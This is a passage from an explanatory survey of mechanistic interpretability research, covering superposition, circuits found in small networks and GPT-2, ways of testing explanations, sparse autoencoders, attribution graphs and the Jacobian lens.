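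With more features, the arrangements became regular. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds 0.31 to each neighbour's readout. A ReLU alone does not remove this interference because it is positive. The network learned slightly negative biases to reduce it, and slightly longer directions to compensate for the biases.

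In a larger experiment with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the researchers calculated what share of a dimension each feature received:

*D*ᵢ = |*w*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ(*ŵ*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

where *ŵ*ᵢ is *w*ᵢ scaled to length 1. For the triangle this gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, as it should when three features share two dimensions equally. The values in the trained networks clustered at a few fractions, including ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra and ⅖ for pentagons. These shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes did not interfere at all.

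The shapes changed when the artificial features, like real ones, were not independent or equally common. The networks tended to put features that often occurred together at right angles to each other when there was room, and to let features that never occurred together interfere. Elhage and colleagues called the neat geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and thought it was probably due in part to their set-up. They were more confident that superposition itself occurs in real networks, but they could not check this in the same way because nobody has a list of a real network's features.

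### Computing with shared neurons

These networks only store features and read them back, but a layer in a real network also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), each feature needs two neurons, so without sharing, 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained network represented more features than it had neurons, and its outputs were still useful approximations.

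This experiment also bears on polysemantic neurons, because each hidden unit is a real neuron with its own ReLU. The hidden numbers in the storage networks had no ReLU of their own, so rotating all the directions together would have changed nothing. With dense features, each neuron served one feature. At moderate sparsity, some neurons had one job and others were highly polysemantic. Many of these had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations suggested one meaning and their weaker activations several. Researchers had already noticed this pattern in language models.

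*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that shares neurons much more heavily. It computes, for every pair of features, whether both are active. The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair, ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. In the paper's design, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it activates when at least two features in its subset are active. To check a particular pair, we average all the neurons connected to both features. Some of these neurons will also respond to other active features, but if few features are active at once, these extra responses add very little to the average.

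This kind of sharing has a limit. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers networks that can compute any chosen list of *k* such pairs just by changing the weights. The *k* pairs can be listed in *k*! orders, and each order needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold about *k* log *k* bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of *n* neurons has about *n*² weights per layer. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *n*² must be at least proportional to *k* log *k*. The network therefore needs at least on the order of √(*k* log *k*) neurons, and *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* new features. For 1,000 neurons that is about 100,000 features, ignoring constant factors. The number of features they could store without computing them grows exponentially with *n*.

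The bound applies to a network design that can handle every list. A network with one fixed task can need fewer neurons, as does the design by Hänni and colleagues, which always computes the same pairs.

It is less clear how often ordinary training finds solutions of this kind. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network that Braun and colleagues trained in 2025. The network had 50 neurons and was trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so it appeared to be computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the task had accidentally included some linear mixing of the features, and that the advantage vanished without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later changed the training objective to penalize large errors more heavily, and the network learned to use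 five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for ten to twelve features. So training can produce computation in superposition, but at least for this task it depended on how the researchers measured error.

### The wrong units

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't interfere with each other. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that a network's random initial weights can also lead to one neuron representing several features, and that training can leave it that way even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes to the polysemanticity of a trained model.

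If superposition is the main cause, neurons are the wrong units for reading a network. In the triangle, the first stored number rises with the first feature and falls with the other two, so it makes little sense alone. The right units are the three directions, which outnumber the stored numbers. We also can't find them by identifying one direction, removing it and examining what is left, because removing *w*₁ from the plane leaves only a line, on which the second and third features point in opposite directions.

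Some connections would still be meaningless even if we found the directions. In the triangle, the first feature contributes −½ to the second feature's readout only because of how the features are stored, so we can't use this number to infer how they are related. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole network.

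Elhage and colleagues saw two basic ways forward, which could be combined. One was to train networks that have no superposition. A penalty on hidden activations was enough to do this in the toy models, but they expected removing superposition to make a large model perform much worse. The other was to take an ordinary network and search for its feature directions afterwards. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Monosemanticity* with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions.

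Most of the field followed the second route. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) observes that most current tools work with learned features or other directions, and few work with neurons. Superposition remained the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons until October 2026, when Cammarata, one of the researchers who had found the car circuit, disputed it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

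## Has any network been reverse-engineered completely?

A complete explanation of a network has to show how its units, whether neurons or directions, combine to turn inputs into outputs. Researchers have come closest with small networks trained on exact tasks, where they can run every possible input and already know the correct answers. The best-known of these networks does addition.

### Addition on a circle

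In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer to add two numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic the count returns to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has four attention heads, 512 neurons and roughly 226,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to get nearly all the others right.

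Its method is to place the numbers around a circle, with the number *a* at the angle *wa*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. Adding two angles then adds the numbers modulo 113, because a full turn changes nothing. The network stores each position as two coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), so it needs the coordinates of the combined angle, which follow from the standard addition formulas:

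cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The attention and MLP layers compute these two values. The last matrices then give every candidate answer *c* a score, using the same formula with *c* subtracted:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This step is linear because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants that the weights can store. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

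With *k* = 14, each step of 1 turns the angle by about 44.6 degrees. In the sum 100 + 20, the number 100 has the coordinates (−0.768, 0.640) and 20 has (−0.990, 0.139). The addition formulas turn these into (0.67, −0.74), the position of 7 on the circle. So 7 gets a score of 1, but 15 gets 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a full turn. The network avoids such near-ties by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 7 gets 5 and 15 gets only 1.4.

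### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues looked for this structure with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. An arbitrary list of 113 numbers needs waves of all 56 possible frequencies. In the embedding matrix, only six frequencies had waves of significant size, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that maps the neurons to the scores was a sum of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, plus a remainder of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

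Each of these patterns reads from one direction in the neurons' activations. If the explanation is right, the ten directions should carry cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) for the five frequencies. These formulas accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation along those directions. The addition formula for the cosine also requires two products with coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and for *k* = 14 the researchers measured 44.6 and −43.6.

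They then changed the network to see what its performance depended on. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply raised the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the scores had been making performance slightly worse. When they deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than random guessing. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, which raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

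The explanation also accounts for grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on new pairs. The network memorised its training pairs early but began to get new ones right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method had been growing since about pass 1,400. The jump came when the training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

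*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the work to other mathematical operations, describes the algorithm as completely understandable. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP layer's output fits the formulas, but not how its ReLUs produce that output. A ReLU layer cannot multiply two numbers exactly, so it must approximate the products. The later paper argues that such layers do this by numerical integration, which means approximating an integral by a sum of many terms.

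### The same task, another algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. The method described above, which they call the Clock, uses attention heads to multiply. A head can do this because it scales the information it copies by a proportion that itself depends on the input. When they held these proportions constant, the network learned the other method, which they call the Pizza.

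The Pizza starts from the same circle but takes the average of the two points. The first coordinate of the average is

½(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

and the second has a sine in place of the last cosine. The average therefore lies on a line through the centre, at half the combined angle. To double that angle, the network can use the approximation cos(2*t*) ≈ |cos(*t*)| − |sin(*t*)|, which needs only absolute values, and ReLU neurons can supply those.

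A network that uses this method can be recognised by the factor cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2), which makes the scores small when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, so the average doesn't distinguish their sums. In the network with constant attention, the scores did depend on *a* − *b* in this way. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network compensated for the small scores by using several circles with different frequencies. It got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

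Both kinds of network can answer every sum correctly, so checking their answers can't tell them apart. Some networks also learned other methods. Only 34% of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later detailed analysis. An explanation of one network therefore has to be tested again on another, even when both solve the same task perfectly.

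### Turning an explanation into a proof

Replacing parts of a network with formulas shows how good an explanation is on average. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) sought a guarantee instead. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

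The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1 in its value, regardless of its position in the list, and copies what it attends to. If the list contains 63 and 50, the 63 gets nearly ten million times as much attention as the 50.

Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but this takes a huge amount of computation. Gross and colleagues used the explanation to write shorter proofs. One of them ignores the order of the numbers and checks only lists with at most three different values, because the mathematics of attention guarantees that if the network succeeds on these lists, it succeeds on the rest. The shortest proofs also use the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size.

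| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation (best result) | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and three unexplained parts can each take away up to 2. A proof has to allow for a loss of 6, so it can't certify the answer, even if the three parts largely cancel in practice. In these networks, the matrix that determines attention consists almost entirely of one pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next. But this matrix is a product of several others, and when the researchers simplified each of those separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the proof guaranteed almost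 nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to build up, which would be a serious obstacle for deeper networks.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge any explanation of how a network works. A program receives the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A wrong explanation can lead to a weak guarantee or a long proof, but not to a false guarantee. Running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee with no explanation, so the guarantee has to be judged together with the proof's length. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for the networks that fitted the explanation more closely, but they concede that the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the networks.

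### A circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a behaviour that GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, had learned from ordinary text. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated 100,000 sentences like this from 15 templates. The model scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

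They worked backwards from the output, asking at each stage which heads affected the parts they had already found. Their explanation has three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads look back to the first one and register that the name is a repeat.
2. Other heads carry this to the end of the sentence, mainly as information about where the first "John" stands, and steer later heads away from it.
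3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two classes provide a second way of detecting the repeat. The "negative name movers" lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. The researchers discovered the "backup name movers" when they removed all the name movers and the lead fell by only 5%, because these other heads had taken over their function.

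To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues switched off every head outside it. The lead fell to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. That figure overstates how much of the model they explained, because they left all the MLP layers running and did not explain them. The model could no longer do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were removed. They also could not explain what determines where the heads in the second step attend.

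A harder test was to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two should still behave alike. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at once. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and model differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original lead.

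Wang and colleagues did use their explanation to predict a mistake. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When an extra sentence about Mary made both names repeat, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and that some heads behaved in ways their analysis did not cover when the model processed them.

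### Two parts that cancel

The simplest tool in these studies is ablation, which removes a part's output, and the result depends on what replaces it. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since later parts may rely on a head's usual output. Wang and colleagues therefore used each head's average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps whatever is constant. Activation patching, which is more targeted, runs the network on one input but gives a chosen part the value it had on another. This shows whether the output depends on the difference between that part's two values.

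Both tests can mislead. Suppose a network adds up three parts, *A* = *x*, *B* = 3*x* and *C* = −3*x*. The output is always *x*, because *B* and *C* cancel. For the input *x* = 1, we can intervene in several ways:

| Intervention | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Set *B* to 0 | −2 |
| Set *B* and *C* to 0 | 1 |
| Give *B* its value for *x* = 2 | 4 |
| Give *B* and *C* their values for *x* = 2 | 1 |
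| Give *B* its value for *x* = 2 and *C* its value for *x* = 5 | −8 |
| Give *A* its value for *x* = 2 | 2 |

Ablating *B* alone suggests that it is vital, but ablating *B* and *C* together suggests that neither does anything. The explanation "*A* passes the input along" matches the network's output perfectly but is wrong about what happens inside. The error matters if an unusual input disturbs only one of *B* and *C*.

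There is a similar case in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup name movers and the negative name movers, which work against the name movers. The smaller circuit's lead was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's lead was off by 0.46. By this measure, leaving out heads they knew to be at work made the explanation look better. Gauderis and colleagues call a match between outputs alone "behavioural faithfulness".

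If ablating part of a network changes the output, this shows that the part matters on those inputs, but not what it computes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws this distinction between causal relevance and computational role. An ablation with no effect shows even less, because another part may have compensated for the one removed.

### Testing a whole hypothesis

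Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests an entire explanation at once. Researchers first state which parts of the network matter and what each one represents. They then run the network, replacing its internal values with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), this means intervening on every connection in the network. For example, if a head represents only the position of the first "John", its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other sentence where the repeated name first appears in the same position. If performance drops, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

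An explanation can be wrong even if performance holds up. In the three-part network, we can test the claim that *B* and *C* don't matter by replacing both with values from random inputs. If both values come from the same input, they still cancel, and we don't detect that the claim is false. We do detect it when the values come from different inputs, because the output then jumps to something like −8.

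Causal abstraction, set out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), is a stricter test. Researchers propose an algorithm and match each of its variables to a part of the network. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check that the outputs agree. Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and storing the result in a particular group of neurons. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, but give that group the values it had for 4, 5 and 6. With the same change, the algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, and matches the algorithm for other combinations, we have good evidence that the group holds the partial sum and that the network uses it.

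*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of these tests and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. But even full causal abstraction tests only the claims in the hypothesis. If our algorithm for the three-part network has one variable, stored in *A*, then setting it to 2 should give an output of 2, and it does. To detect the cancelling pair, we would have to make and test a claim about *B* by itself.

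The results also depend on which inputs and swaps the researchers try. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, object to reducing a causal abstraction test to a single score, because a high average can hide a class of inputs on which the explanation fails. They sort the inputs by whether the explanation holds or fails, then look for what separates the two groups. Wang and colleagues' 87% is such an average, taken over sentences from 15 templates.

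### Full understanding at 32 parameters

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a survey from July 2026, still names the indirect-object circuit among the strongest evidence that reverse-engineering works, but describes such successes as narrow in scope. Researchers have since traced circuits in transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, and Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons in a retrained InceptionV1 are easy to interpret. But a complete account must also explain how all the parts work together.

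In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) applied an unusually strict standard for explaining a network, which requires deducing the network's accuracy from its weights without testing it on examples. ARC studied networks from *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny networks, the largest of which has 1,408 parameters. Each network in the family that ARC studied longest takes in a list of numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second largest.

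ARC calls an explanation complete if it leaves little to coincidence. To measure this, ARC counts, in bits, every fact about the weights that had to be checked rather than derived, and adds any remaining surprise about the accuracy. The total should be no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC's explanation of the smallest network in the family, which has 10 parameters and works on lists of two numbers, meets this standard. ARC checked the network's linear regions one by one and deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, using around 40 bits.

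The next network has 32 parameters, takes lists of three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC shortened the analysis by using approximate symmetries in the weights. This is the largest of its networks that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands.

ARC also put substantial effort into understanding a network with 432 parameters and 16 neurons, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out what five of the neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number up to the step before last, and others compare the latest number with the largest of a selection of the numbers so far. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the remaining 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of the handmade network or keep track of the errors in its approximations.

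Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The modular-addition network has about 500 times as many weights as the 432-parameter network, but its task is so regular that five frequencies capture nearly everything it does. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the smaller network. The two results are also judged by different standards, since Nanda and colleagues did not try to derive their network's accuracy from its weights. ARC says that even estimating the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights, as efficiently as by running it on random examples, would be a major breakthrough. Because large language models can easily do the same task, ARC regards understanding networks like this one as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models.

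## Can the layers be replaced by simpler, readable substitutes?

ARC needed considerable effort to explain a network with 32 parameters, so researchers don't expect to work through a language model's weights in the same way. Instead, they usually train a second, simpler network to imitate part of the model, and then study the imitation. How much this teaches them about the original depends on how closely the two networks match and whether both reach the same results by the same steps.

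### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known substitute is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Because of superposition, the dictionary has more entries than the layer has dimensions.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the standard version. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a list *z* with one number for each dictionary entry, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation *x̂* of the activation:

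*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*),  *x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Each column of the matrix *D* is one direction in the dictionary, and *b* and *c* are biases. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the numbers in *z* to zero. Researchers choose the penalty's strength, λ.

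The triangle of three features in two dimensions can serve as a dictionary with directions (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87). Suppose the encoder uses the same directions, the biases are zero and λ is 0.1. If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.8, the activation is (0.8, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, so after the ReLU, *z* is (0.8, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the first direction by 0.8 and returns (0.8, 0), which equals the original activation. The reconstruction error is therefore 0, and the loss is 0.08, all from the penalty.

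Training would still change this encoder. If it gave 0.75 instead of 0.8, the error would rise to 0.0025, but the penalty would fall to 0.075, so the total would be slightly lower, at 0.0775. The penalty therefore makes SAEs underestimate how active features are. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK SAE, which has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest numbers in *z*.

If the second feature is also active, with strength 0.4, the activation becomes (0.6, 0.35), and the dot products are 0.6, 0 and −0.6. The decoder returns (0.6, 0), so the second feature is missing from the description. The dictionary has the right direction for it, but interference from the first feature reduced its dot product to 0.

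Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens of text. To find out what an entry stands for, researchers look at passages where it is active. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes one entry for phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Many other entries had no clear pattern, or were also active on text unrelated to their apparent meaning.

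To measure how much the SAE had lost, the researchers then replaced the real activation in GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction and let the later layers run as usual. GPT-4's predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on another common measure, but that measure compares the damage with that from setting the whole activation to zero, which harms the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good.

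A larger dictionary reduces the error, and OpenAI thought that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. But Gao and colleagues could fit the trend in their experiments much better by assuming that some error would remain however large the SAE became. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a sparse sum of directions can't capture.

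A perfect reconstruction also would not prove that the dictionary was good. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited size could give every possible activation its own entry. It would then have no error and only one active entry at a time, without explaining anything.

### From activations to layers

An SAE describes what is present at one point in a network, but not how the network computed it or what later layers do with it. One remedy is to apply the SAE to something other than activations. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much each hidden neuron in an image classifier contributed to the answer, then trained an SAE on these contributions to find groups of neurons that act together. Removing a few channels (sets of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different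 parts of the image) identified this way made the network much worse at recognising black widow spiders, but hardly affected its recognition of other classes.

In language models, researchers more often use transcoders. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. This makes connections between features much easier to follow. With an SAE on each side of an MLP layer, an earlier feature affects a later one through all the layer's polysemantic neurons, and the effect depends on which of them are active. A transcoder feature skips those neurons and adds a fixed direction, multiplied by the feature's activation, to the predicted output.

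Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. For the third layer, this gives

*a*₃ = JumpReLU(*E*₃*x*₃),  *ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

Here *x*₃ is the residual stream, *a*₃ lists the activations of the third layer's features, and *ŷ*₃ approximates the MLP layer's output. *D*₁₃ holds the directions that first-layer features write to the third layer, and so on. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, both summed over all layers.

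A cross-layer transcoder gives a shorter description because its features can write to several layers. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, produced a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated other Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer. But if the model builds up the concept step by step, the shorter description is wrong about how the model works.

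The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. An average of 235 features were active per token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a small research model with 18 layers, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. When this transcoder replaced all the small model's MLP layers at once, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

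### How an attribution graph is built

A substitute that agrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention proportions and the factors it uses for normalisation. From then on, they hold these fixed.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder. For every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's, so the corrected substitute gives exactly the model's answer.
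3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the answer. These contributions become the arrows of an attribution graph.
4. They remove the nodes and arrows that matter least to the answer.

Fixing attention and normalisation leaves the features' own thresholds as the only non-linearities. A feature with activation 2 and a connection of weight 1.5 to a later feature then adds exactly 3 to the later feature's value before its threshold. That value is the sum of the contributions from features, tokens and error terms. Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, because their causes cannot be traced with this method.

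Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, with a 20% reduction in the share of behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group related features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have first identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or memorised the answer from similar sentences.

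In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, so the model seems to use the two-step recall and the shortcut in parallel.

To check this, the researchers intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave something other than a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This last result is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because we would not expect it if the model had only memorised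 a link between Dallas and Austin.

This case was favourable, because Lindsey and colleagues chose their published examples from their successes. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in the published examples they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error terms are one reason. In a sample graph that Ameisen and colleagues published, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to nodes, weighted by each node's importance. But only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error term. With ordinary transcoders, that figure was 37%. On a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not find out what made the model refuse.

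The fixed attention proportions are another reason. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but omits the more interesting fact that an attention head attended to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for prompts like this. In July 2025 the team added a way to explain attention in terms of features, listed as follow-up work on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

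### One linear map per layer

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, replaces everything from one layer to the end of the network with a single matrix.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which records how much each output of a function changes when each input rises slightly. For a ReLU network, it is the matrix that Chu and colleagues' OpenBox computes for one linear region. In a transformer, the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last one describes how a small change to the residual stream would alter the final stream, and through it the scores of possible next tokens. It is different for every prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes how the lens averages it:

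*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*,  lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*Jh*))

Here *h* is the stream at the chosen layer and *h*′ is the final stream at the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. *U* is the model's last matrix, norm is its usual normalisation, and softmax turns the token scores into proportions that add up to 1. For each layer and token, the lens gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

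When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list at several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed at later layers by "seven". When asked to think of a sport and name it, the model answered "soccer", but the researchers could change its answer to "rugby" by swapping the soccer direction for the rugby direction. An older method, the logit lens, applies *U* directly to the middle layers, as if *J* changed nothing. It agrees with the Jacobian lens near the end of the network but gives less readable results in earlier layers.

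Averaging removes whatever depends on context. A direction that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half cancels out in the lens's average, just as the effects of *x*₁ do in the exclusive-or network. Some of this loss is intended, because the slopes for a single prompt mix a general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is doing with the concept on that prompt, and the researchers wanted only the general tendency. But the lens cannot show how the later layers arrive at their answer on a given prompt, since this depends on which neurons are on and where the heads attend.

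The lens also covers only part of what a model represents. A sparse sum of its directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but that small part can strongly affect the model's answers. The researchers split the directions for various concepts into a part that the lens could express, with a median of 6 to 7% of the variation, and the rest. When they swapped one concept for another using only the expressible part, the new concept moved into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they used only the rest. The lens has no entry for concepts that take more than one token to write, though the researchers describe extensions for these. In roughly the first third of the network, its lists are mostly unreadable.

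Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. A plain average gives every token position equal weight, even those with very noisy slopes. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor lists. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. It reduces the noise, but it is still one linear map per layer, so it doesn't restore the dependence on context.

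There is still little evidence from outside Anthropic. In the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda reports replicating some of the findings on an open-weight model. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, found that the lens ranked the correct token lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. The test used 30 and then 150 text sequences instead of about 1,000, on a small, old model, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

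### Similar outputs, different mechanisms

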